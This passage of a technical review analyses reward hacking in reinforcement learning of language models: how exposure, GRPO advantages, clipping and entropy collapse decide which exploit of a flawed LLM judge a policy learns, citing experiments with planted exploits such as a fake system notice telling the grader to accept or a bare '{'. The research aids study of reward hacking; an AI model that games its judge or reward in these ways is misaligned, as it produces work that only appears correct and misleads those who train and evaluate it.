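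But a run that is certain to escape may still take a very long time. In the same paper's simulation of 20 actions, the policy started with 88% of its samples on the second-best action, worth about 0.95. It needed about 8 million single-sample updates to leave that action for the best one, worth about 0.97. That equals the samples in about 31,000 steps of 256, although the simulated rewards were much noisier than a typical frozen judge's scores. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a sampled run of the softmax policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, if no two actions have the same average reward. The proof allows unlimited updates, so it gives little indication of which exploit a run of 300 steps will end on.

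### The argument about the update equation

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn object that one kind of event can reinforce a policy without limit. In their example, a sentence has two continuations, "wedding" with a reward of 1 and "party" with a reward of 0.5. The baseline is a running estimate of the expected reward that jumps to the latest reward after each try. "Wedding" gets an advantage of 1 the first time, which raises the estimate to 1. "Party" then gets −0.5 and lowers the estimate to 0.5, so the next "wedding" gets +0.5. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so the probability of "wedding" approaches 1 even though "party" still earns half the reward.

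Turner's remedy is to compare each reward with the model's estimate of the reward for that specific action. The updates stop once those estimates are accurate, which leaves "wedding" at about 62% in Turner's example. The method effectively adds each action's reward to its starting logit once, which gives the same policy as a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$. In the running example, that would leave A at 2.7% and B at 0.7%. Unless someone scaled up the rewards, the method would avoid lock-in there mainly by barely training the policy.

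Einhorn trained a tiny transformer to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, which alternates between cooperating and defecting. The new method avoided collapsing onto one strategy, but its results varied between runs, and the policy seemed to drift towards choosing at random. A planned comparison on text adventures failed because the models never learned to play.

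One commenter argued that the value estimate's learning rate caused the swings in the baseline, and that collapse was an exploration problem, not a result of those swings. Turner replied that the new method converges even with a constant learning rate. GRPO recomputes its baseline for every group, so this cycle doesn't arise there. Turner later came to think that RLHF was less responsible for collapse in language models than assumed in the post, but still thought the analysis held under its own assumptions.

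### Evidence from language models

Nearly all of these results concern policies with a separate number for each action. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, which can either reduce the effects of luck or spread them. If an exploit works on many prompts, its samples add up across the batch, so failing to sample it on one prompt matters less. But an update on one prompt can also make the exploit more common on others, including prompts where the policy has never tried it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) simulates reward hacking on programming problems and includes such effects between prompts.

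The weights also matter in ways that differences in sampling cannot explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, and the results still differed.

Few experiments on language models test early luck directly. The clearest sign of its effect comes from a random-number test by GX-Chen and colleagues, in which most collapsed runs settled on 1 but some settled on 2, although both answers earned the same reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), repeated runs of one 8-billion-parameter agent seemed to end in either collapse or the study's best result. The paper presents this pattern as a hypothesis because it had only six samples.

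Deng and colleagues provide much more data, but only on the timing of hacking. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times with different seeds and recorded when at least half of the responses were hacks. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median of the other five, the average error was 24%, and for one recipe it was 45%. Chance clearly affected when hacking took over, but it could not affect which exploit won because each environment had only one built-in loophole.

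The best evidence suggests that luck plays a small role when one exploit has a clear head start. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to produce two known exploits at low rates, then trained it with GRPO against a language-model judge. They tested three pairs of exploits, with two seeds each. In each pair, the same exploit took hold first with both seeds, and it was the one with the greater *exposure*, meaning more rewarded samples expected per step. It collected between 378 and 670 rewarded samples before it took hold. Random variation in a count of 400 is about 5%, far smaller than the gap in exposure, which was at least twofold in every pair. Chance would matter much more between exploits with nearly equal exposure, but how much more can't be measured from these six runs, because every pair had a clear favourite.

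## Predicting which exploit comes first and when another replaces it

A judge's flaws alone do not determine which exploit a policy learns. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a small language model re-judging any answer that a rule-based checker rejected. After about 450 iterations, the policy was answering with a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish, and the judge marked these answers correct. That judge was a fine-tuned version of another model, which the policy never exploited when it was the judge instead. Yet in a separate test with ready-made tricks, the original model accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned one, and it accepted empty symbols 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned one.

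*From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests that the policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws. Lyu and colleagues explain more specifically that a test of the judge measures only what the judge accepts, while training reinforces an exploit only if the policy also produces it. The test's averages also hid a large difference on "{", the string the policy had found. In their audit, the fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%.

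Exposure, the number of rewarded samples to expect per step at the start of training, combines the two factors:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, propensity is how often the starting policy produces the exploit, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose the judge in the running example could only accept or reject, and accepted exploit A 80% of the time and exploit B 90% of the time. With 256 responses per step, A would have an exposure of 4.1 and B of 1.2. A should take hold first, even though the judge accepts B at a higher rate.

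### The runs

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on math problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 families of exploit, 13 of which came from *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The families include a lone symbol, a bare "True", a fake system notice telling the grader to accept, a claim that "advanced algorithms" confirmed the answer, a claim that unnamed theorems prove it, and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

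The model produced these exploits on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three runs from an unseeded policy showed no exploitation. The researchers therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three starting policies so that every exploit had each share once. This made an exploit's propensity independent of how easily it fooled a judge. Before training, the researchers measured propensities on 4,000 samples and false-positive rates on 471 problems, and recorded every exposure.

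The 36 main runs used seven judges. Combining four of the judges with two problem sets, hard and easy, and three starting policies gave 24 runs. The other three judges, used only on hard problems, added nine, and the last three runs were unseeded. Hard problems were those the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and easy problems were those it had solved five to seven times. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The judge's verdict was the only reward, with no KL penalty.

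Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 evaluation problems twice. An exploit's rate was the share of these 200 answers that used it, were wrong and got past the judge. An exploit had an *event* when its rate was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row, and the first of the two counted as the onset. Five points is only ten extra answers in 200, which is far short of lock-in, but an exploit that got this far usually went on to crowd out the others.

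### Which exploit came first

Exploits took hold in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in its run, where exposure is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in two. In five, it ranked highest on neither.

False-positive rates did nearly as well as exposure at the broader task of separating the exploits that took hold from those that never did. In random pairs with one exploit of each kind, drawn from the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranks the one that took hold higher 97% of the time, the false-positive rate 94% and propensity 85%. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help. The fine-tuned judge from the opening puzzle was more accurate than the original, but policies exploited it in all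 three hard-problem runs. They exploited the original in one, the only run in which the original's highest exposure passed 1.92. No exploit in the main runs took hold from an exposure below 1.92.

The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Each of the six runs with two planted exploits, described in the previous section, had its own starting policy. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs so that the exploits ranked differently by exposure than by one of its two factors. This table lists each exploit's exposure, with its false-positive rate in brackets.

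| Judge | More exposed exploit | Less exposed exploit | Onset of the more exposed | Onset of the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Advanced algorithms": 3.33 (61%) | Unnamed theorems: 1.35 (90%) | step 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Advanced algorithms": 3.37 (61%) | Unnamed theorems: 0.89 (90%) | step 50 | step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 4.33 (69%) | "Thought process:": 1.46 (86%) | step 40 | step 50 |
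| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 4.55 (69%) | "Thought process:": 1.24 (86%) | step 40 | step 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unnamed theorems: 3.23 (90%) | System notice: 1.43 (30%) | step 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unnamed theorems: 3.66 (90%) | System notice: 1.55 (30%) | step 50 | none |

The false-positive rate alone would have picked the wrong exploit in the first four runs, and propensity alone in the last two.

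### Why onset scales as one over exposure

In the simplest account of the timing, an exploit takes hold after a fixed number $K$ of rewarded samples. If it gets $x$ of them per step, that takes $K/x$ steps, so doubling this exposure halves the wait. Across the 12 first events, Lyu and colleagues found that onset came at roughly step $281/x^{1.03}$, with an exponent very close to the 1 in this rule. For the running example, their fit gives an onset at about step 66 for A and step 240 for B.

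But neither quantity was constant. In the main runs, exploits had accumulated between 234 and 804 rewarded samples when they took hold, and they accumulated them at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial exposure because every reward made the exploit more common. It is a little surprising that the rule still holds despite this variation.

An equation by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, suggests why. They model GRPO with two kinds of response. If $p$ is the share of one kind and $\Delta$ is how far its average advantage exceeds the other's, then

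$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The square is there because a rare response is not only seldom sampled but also gains little share from a given change in its logit. While $p$ is small and $\Delta$ steady, the solution is

$$\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p} = \eta\,\Delta\, t,$$

so the time to reach a given level is roughly proportional to $1/p_0$. The number of rewarded samples collected along the way grows only with $\ln(p/p_0)$. An exploit that starts half as common therefore takes about twice as long but needs only slightly more rewards, which is nearly the counting rule.

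If growth were purely exponential, halving the starting frequency would only add a fixed number of steps. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports something like this for common exploits. Each run trained Llama 3.2-1B to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of the first stories and reached half of them at step 18. "Forgotten" began five times as common but needed 11 steps, where the inverse rule would give fewer than four. The inverse rule fit rare words better. "Copper", at 0.31%, took 45 steps, while "Tuesday", at half that frequency, was in just under half the stories at step 100. The learning rate was a hundred times higher than in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, so the two sets of timings aren't directly comparable.

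### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

Exploits with exposures of up to 9.4 went nowhere on easy problems. Part of the reason is how GRPO scales rewards. When a judge only accepts or rejects, the advantage of an accepted response in a group of eight depends only on $q$, the share of the group that the judge accepts:

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

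If the judge accepts one response in eight, that response has an advantage of about 2.47. (The similar example in the first section gave 2.65 because it divided the sum of squared deviations by eight rather than seven.) Each accepted response has an advantage of 0.94 if the judge accepts four, 0.35 if it accepts seven, and 0 if it accepts all eight.

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. That difference seems too small to explain why nothing happened on the easy problems.

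The rest of the explanation is that the judge also rejects some samples of the exploit, and those count against it. If $q_0$ is the share of all responses that the judge accepts at the start, the average advantage of an exploit is about

$$\frac{\text{false-positive rate} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}.$$

The fine-tuned judge accepts "{" 63% of the time. Where it accepts 20% of all responses, the expression for "{" is about +1.1. Where it accepts 64%, the expression is −0.02, so on average the updates leave the frequency of "{" unchanged. Weighting propensity by this expression instead of by the false-positive rate raised the ranking test result from 97% to 99%, mostly by moving the exploits on easy problems down the list. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

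Easy tasks give this protection only when the exploit replaces a good answer. Under a pass/fail judge, an exploit earns no more reward than a correct solution. Prime Intellect instead added a bonus for the word "silver" on top of the reward for following writing instructions. When the instructions were so easy that every response already followed them, only the word could raise a response's reward above the rest of its group, and half the responses contained "silver" by about step 50. This took up to 77 steps with moderately hard instructions and 38 steps with instructions that almost no response could fully satisfy.

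The order of problems may matter for the same reason. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy coding problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

### Biases that accompany good answers

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) also add a bonus to the ordinary score, to cause hacking on purpose. In their testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores each response against a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a dataset of general instructions and another of health questions, rewarding one feature per run. They dated the onset of hacking to the step where the total reward had risen clearly above the rubric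 score and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses.

| Dataset | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A fixed three-part format | step 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 |
| Health | A friendly closing tone | step 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | step 91 | 0.91 |
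| Health | Self-praise | step 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature occurred more in poor answers. On both datasets, features that occurred more in good answers took hold sooner. Wang and colleagues think this happens because training on the real task reinforces whatever accompanies success. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a related effect for judges that accept or reject answers. If a change in the policy's weights that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrong answers the judge accepts over correct ones, then learning the task increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

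Six runs are weak evidence for the pattern, which also depends on when one measures the ratio. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for the three-part format and 0.78 for particular words on health questions, yet the words took hold 210 steps earlier. Starting frequency may explain much of the pattern. No hacking appeared in two further settings (a friendly tone on instructions and the fixed format on health questions), and Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare there.

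Most hacking spread fast once it began, but the format bias on instructions took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, regardless of bonus size. When asked directly for this format, Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. This fits Dymetman's suggestion that training favours responses a policy can reproduce reliably.

No CHERRL run contains two exploits, so CHERRL cannot show which of two would displace the other. Most work on coding has the same limitation. Lyu and colleagues cite CATCH, a 2026 testbed for coding tasks with built-in loopholes, for the finding that initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward affect when hacking emerges. But in the coding runs by Deng and colleagues, hacks sometimes took much longer to become dominant in a policy that had hacked more often before training than in one that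 had hacked less. Exposure probably predicts the order of exploits within a run better than it predicts their timing across different policies and training settings.

### How much room is left for chance

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of their runs with one exploit blocked by a rule, after recording a prediction for each. In two runs, they blocked the exploit with the highest false-positive rate, and the same exploit took hold first as before. In a third, they blocked the exploit that had originally come first, and the one ranked next by exposure replaced it. The false-positive rate alone predicted none of the four outcomes.

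The fourth prediction failed. Based on exposure, the fake system notice should have taken hold, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely above the overall rate of 26%, so it had almost no advantage and stayed rare. The claim about "advanced algorithms", with an exposure of 2.04, took hold instead. The claim about unnamed theorems came second, even though it had an exposure of 2.15 and fooled the judge more often, which put it about 30% ahead after accounting for advantage. Chance may well have decided the order, since the exposures were so close.

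The scatter around the timing fit gives a rough estimate of how often the less exposed of two exploits would come first. Onsets typically missed the fitted line by a factor of about 1.5. If two exploits in one run each varied that much independently, the less exposed one would come first about 9% of the time when the exposures differed twofold, and about 31% of the time when they differed by 30%. The true figures are probably lower, because some of the scatter comes from the judge and starting policy, which both exploits in a run share. Measuring them would take many runs with the same starting policy and judge, changing only the random samples, and Lyu and colleagues did no runs of this kind.

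Planting exploits in the fine-tuning data is a bigger limitation. They made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. The two-exploit runs used 3% to 3.8%, nearer to the 1% that was enough to make hacking resurface in Countdown-Code, another 2026 experiment. Without planting, this policy's exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted everything, and the fitted line would put the onset at around step 10,000. The unplanted 7-billion-parameter policy in *From Accuracy to Robustness* needed about 450 steps. A line fitted to one 1.5-billion-parameter policy cannot be extrapolated to that larger model and its different training setup.

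It is also hard to measure the propensity of an exploit that is too rare to sample. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tried to estimate it by giving a model the opening words of exploit-minded reasoning, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated three exploits in a billion attempts, but the measured rate was about three in ten thousand. Most early exploits had followed innocent-looking reasoning, which the method did not cover. The model was trained by fine-tuning, not with rewards. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected, possibly because the Qwen 3 models they used did not generalize hacking from one coding problem to the next.

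### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure depends on the starting policy, which training soon changes. In three of the six runs with two planted exploits, the second exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

The advantage formula explains how one exploit can replace another. Early on, the judge accepts about 21% of all responses, so both "{" at 69% and "Thought process:" at 86% are well above average, and the one that collects rewards faster becomes more common. Once "{" fills nearly the whole group, the group's acceptance rate approaches 69%. The average "{" then has no advantage, but the average "Thought process:" still has one of about 0.37, so it keeps becoming more common. The fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, was competing with an exploit accepted 90% of the time, so its average advantage would have fallen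 to about −2. If the judge accepted two exploits equally often, the early leader would stay ahead.

Lyu and colleagues saw a new exploit follow an earlier one in six runs, and each time the judge accepted the new exploit more often. Something similar may have happened in one of Deng and colleagues' coding environments. Among the programs that passed only the visible example tests, flawed attempts at a real solution were fairly common, and programs with hard-coded outputs were much rarer. But the hard-coded programs eventually dominated, perhaps because they pass the visible tests more reliably.

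A better exploit can take over only if the policy keeps sampling it. The first two runs in the table had the same judge and the same two exploits: a claim about unnamed theorems, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, and a claim about "advanced algorithms", which it accepted 61% of the time. In one run, the theorem claim began with an exposure of only 0.89 but stayed in the samples, and it took hold at step 70. In the other, it began at 1.35 but disappeared from the policy's responses early on, and the "advanced algorithms" claim remained the main exploit until the end.

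## How policy entropy falls and alternatives stop being sampled

The lost theorem claim shows that a policy can stop producing an exploit that its judge would still reward. Policies also lose alternatives in ordinary training, and researchers usually track this by measuring policy entropy. Nearly all of their measurements come from runs with checkable answers, not runs where the policy exploits a judge.

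### The covariance law

At each position in a response, the policy gives every token $a$ a logit $z_a$ and turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi_a = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives how one update changes the entropy at that position, assuming that training can adjust each logit separately.

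Raising one logit makes that token more likely and all the others less likely. Differentiating $H = -\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$ gives the effect on entropy:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + H).$$

The average of $\log \pi_a$ is $-H$, so the bracket measures how far the token's log-probability is above the average. Raising the logit lowers entropy if $\pi_a$ is greater than $e^{-H}$ and raises entropy if it is smaller. At an entropy of 0.69, this threshold is a probability of one half.

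An update changes all the logits at once, by small amounts $\Delta z_a$. Adding up their effects gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + H)\,\Delta z_a = -\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a).$$

The sum is a covariance because it averages the product of each log-probability's distance from its mean with the change in the logit.

The last step depends on the algorithm. The natural policy gradient changes each logit by $\eta A_a$, the learning rate times the advantage, so

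$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log \pi_a,\ A_a).$$

The ordinary softmax gradient changes it by $\eta\,\pi_a A_a$, so $\pi_a A_a$ replaces $A_a$. In both cases, rewarding a likely token lowers entropy and rewarding a rare one raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects.

*CGL* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, argues that the extra factor $\pi_a$ makes entropy fall under GRPO, because tokens that are already likely get the largest updates. In the running example, however, entropy rises at first. If its three kinds of response are treated as three actions, the two rare exploits have the positive advantages, so the covariance of log-probability and advantage is negative, at about −0.033. Along the exact softmax path calculated earlier, the entropy over the three kinds rises from 0.13 at the start to 0.81 when exploit A reaches half of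 all samples, then falls to about 0.1 when A reaches 98%. When a run is learning a rare exploit, its entropy might therefore rise before it collapses.

In mathematics runs, the covariance is usually positive from the start because the policy's likely answers tend to be correct. Cui and colleagues measured it while training the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as one action. It stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled that of entropy loss. It was larger on easy problems, where the policy's confidence was better justified. In the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens, which is why the remedies Clip-Cov and KL-Cov target only such outliers.

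Two training interventions support this account. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one policy with only positive advantages, which ended with an entropy of 0.015, and another with only negative advantages, which ended with an entropy of 0.88. *GRPODropout* (2026) found that leaving some high-probability, well-rewarded responses out of the update reduced entropy collapse.

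### How fast entropy fell

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose mathematics and coding tasks with verifiable answers to avoid reward hacking, and used no KL penalty. Averaged over these runs, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, 94% of the fall in entropy and 93% of the gain in accuracy had occurred.

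They also found that accuracy on held-out problems, $R$, followed entropy along a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling, $b - a$. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the final accuracy of Qwen2.5 models 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

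Cui and colleagues describe this as a trade of entropy for reward, but they doubt that the relationship is universal, because other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and data. In a counterexample, Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of 0.37. Accuracy still rose, and on one competition exam it ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% without the bonus. The curve therefore describes runs in which nothing is done to maintain entropy, and does not show that a policy must lose entropy to improve.

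For exploits, the timing of the entropy drop matters more than the curve. If entropy falls just as early in a run where the policy exploits its judge, a rare exploit can be rewarded for only a short period before the policy narrows. The exploits that Lyu and colleagues planted typically needed 40 or more steps to take hold.

### Clipping narrows the policy even when rewards are random

GRPO inherits from PPO a limit on how far one batch of responses can move the policy. The training code often makes several updates with the same batch. For each token, it tracks the ratio $\rho$ of the current probability to the probability at the time of sampling, and maximises

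$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big).$$

Both limits are usually 0.2. Training stops pushing up a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by 20%, and stops pushing down a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by 20%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the same percentage limit allows unequal absolute changes. In one batch, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.0001 can rise only to 0.00012.

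A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1. The upper limit therefore blocks probability increases only for less likely tokens, and under the covariance law those increases would raise entropy. The lower limit mostly blocks probability decreases for unlikely tokens, which helps to preserve them.

Training with random rewards separates this effect from anything the policy learns. If a coin flip decides each reward, the advantage is unrelated to the policy's probabilities, so the covariance law predicts no change in entropy. Chen and colleagues still saw entropy fall, and they note that the law leaves out clipping. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, also saw entropy fall under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with both clipping limits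 set to 0.2.

Park and colleagues explain why the upper limit has the stronger effect in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When they started from a model with random weights, whose choices are close to uniform, random rewards left entropy roughly constant. They also gave copies of one partly trained model the same next update, changing only the clipping. On its own, the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005.

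Jin and colleagues varied the limits with real rewards, making four updates per batch:

| Upper limit | Lower limit | Entropy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.047 |
| none | none | 0.067 |

Clipping cannot be the only cause, because entropy fell from 0.37 to 0.067 without it. Park and colleagues likewise found that entropy still fell under real rewards when they removed only the upper clipping limit, although it rose under random rewards.

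These results suggest that a policy could lose exploits even if its judge scored them all equally. Clipping would favour whichever wording was already common, and rarer exploits would gain less from each reward.

### Why GRPO loses entropy faster than some other algorithms

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, and RLOO lost considerably less. RLOO made one update per batch, while GRPO went through each batch twice in smaller portions, reusing the same advantages after the policy had already changed, which made the overall change larger. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with an upper clipping limit of 0.28, generally kept more entropy.

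The researchers also found that rounding errors lower entropy. Common training software stores log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding errors in a log-probability are as often up as down, but exponentiating enlarges the upward errors more, so the calculated ratio is too high on average. Rewarded tokens then hit the upper limit too soon and penalised tokens hit the lower limit too late, and both effects lower entropy. When the researchers corrected the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, the entropy of an 8-billion-parameter model under DAPO rose on AppWorld, where it had collapsed before.

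The evidence is mixed on whether repeated updates on each batch lower entropy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either eight updates per batch or one. In both cases, entropy dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps. But Jin and colleagues, using the same model and problem set, found that entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate almost three times as high for their single-update methods, and much smaller batches, and either could explain the disagreement. Petrenko and colleagues themselves expect single-update training to lose entropy when the starting model's confidence already matches the rewards, as it may for a model specialised in mathematics.

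The starting policy also affects how quickly entropy falls. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) applied GRPO to checkpoints with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. The checkpoint fine-tuned for one pass through the data lost 37% of its token entropy between steps 10 and 400. The one fine-tuned for 5.8 passes began with less than a quarter as much entropy and lost 78% of it, so the gap between them widened from about fourfold to twelvefold. Heavy fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may therefore remove rare exploits, first by making them rarer and then by speeding up the entropy collapse.

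### Disputes over the law and over entropy itself

Jin and colleagues also tested the covariance law directly. In five kinds of training run, they recorded both versions of the covariance at each step and compared them with the change in entropy. The correlations were generally weak, which they suspect is due to the optimiser. The derivation assumes that each step simply follows the gradient, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients. Hao and colleagues similarly object that an assumption behind an earlier estimate of entropy change rarely holds in practice. Their own formula for a sampled token also accounts for clipping and the current entropy at its position.

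Yu, Li and Wu (2026) report a result in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that seems to contradict this. They correctly predicted the direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in its size. But they calculated the covariance from the actual changes in the logits, whereas Jin and colleagues used the advantages. The two findings can both be true if entropy changes follow reliably from logit changes, but the advantages are a poor guide to how the logits will change. In that case, the covariance law gives a good explanation of a fall in entropy once it has happened, but a developer cannot reliably predict the next step's entropy from the advantages alone.

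Yu and colleagues also question whether low entropy is a bad sign. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms and grouped the correct solutions by mathematical strategy. One algorithm, GTPO, brought token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, was only slightly below GRPO's. In the table, pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, and the last column compares the effective number of strategies with the number before training.

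| Policy | Accuracy (3B, 7B) | Pass@64 (3B, 7B) | Strategies kept (3B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6%, 36.0% | 92.8%, 94.8% | 100%, 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8%, 71.8% | 93.0%, 93.0% | 94.2%, 89.6% |
| GTPO | 61.0%, 71.0% | 85.6%, 89.6% | 83.7%, 85.9% |

GTPO kept the fewest strategies of the six algorithms and had the lowest reported pass@64 at both model sizes, so its low entropy came with less variety. But it still kept about 85% of the strategies, far more than one would expect from its near-zero entropy. The study used one random seed and one family of models, and it counted only correct solutions with valid reasoning. If exploits behave like these strategies, a policy with very low token entropy could still produce several of them.

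Jin and colleagues found a much closer link between entropy and variety, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but they measured variety by counting repeated word sequences. A hundred differently worded versions of the same exploit would count as highly varied under that measure.

### How often a policy still samples an alternative

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropy does not directly show whether repeated sampling can still produce a correct response. It also does not directly show whether sampling can still produce an exploit. That depends on the exploit's probability, $p$, and the number of responses the run draws. With 256 responses per step, as in the runs by Lyu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, the expected number of responses containing the exploit is $256p$ per step. If $p$ stays constant, the chance of seeing the exploit at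 least once in 300 steps is $1 - (1-p)^{76{,}800}$.

| Probability of the exploit | Average wait for one sample | Chance of at least one in 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 steps | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 steps | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 391 steps | 54% |
| 1 in a million | 3,906 steps | 7% |

Sampling a rare exploit once is seldom enough for it to take hold. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the run would draw it about eight times in 300 steps, while the exploits in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues needed at least 234 rewarded samples. Clipping also slows the recovery. If the exploit is rare because of one unlikely token, and each rewarded sample raises that token's probability by the full 20% that clipping allows, eight samples make the exploit only about four times as common. Meanwhile, every reward for the dominant exploit lowers the rare one's probability again.

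Larger batches shorten the wait proportionally. Cui and colleagues drew 4,096 responses at a time, which would cut the average wait for an alternative with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled from 39 batches to between two and three.

An exploit can become this rare while the average token entropy hardly changes, because the entropy of a whole response is the sum of the entropies at its positions. If a 500-token response averages 0.25 nats per token, the total is 125 nats. If the average falls to 0.24, the total falls by 5 nats, and the effective number of different responses shrinks by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150.

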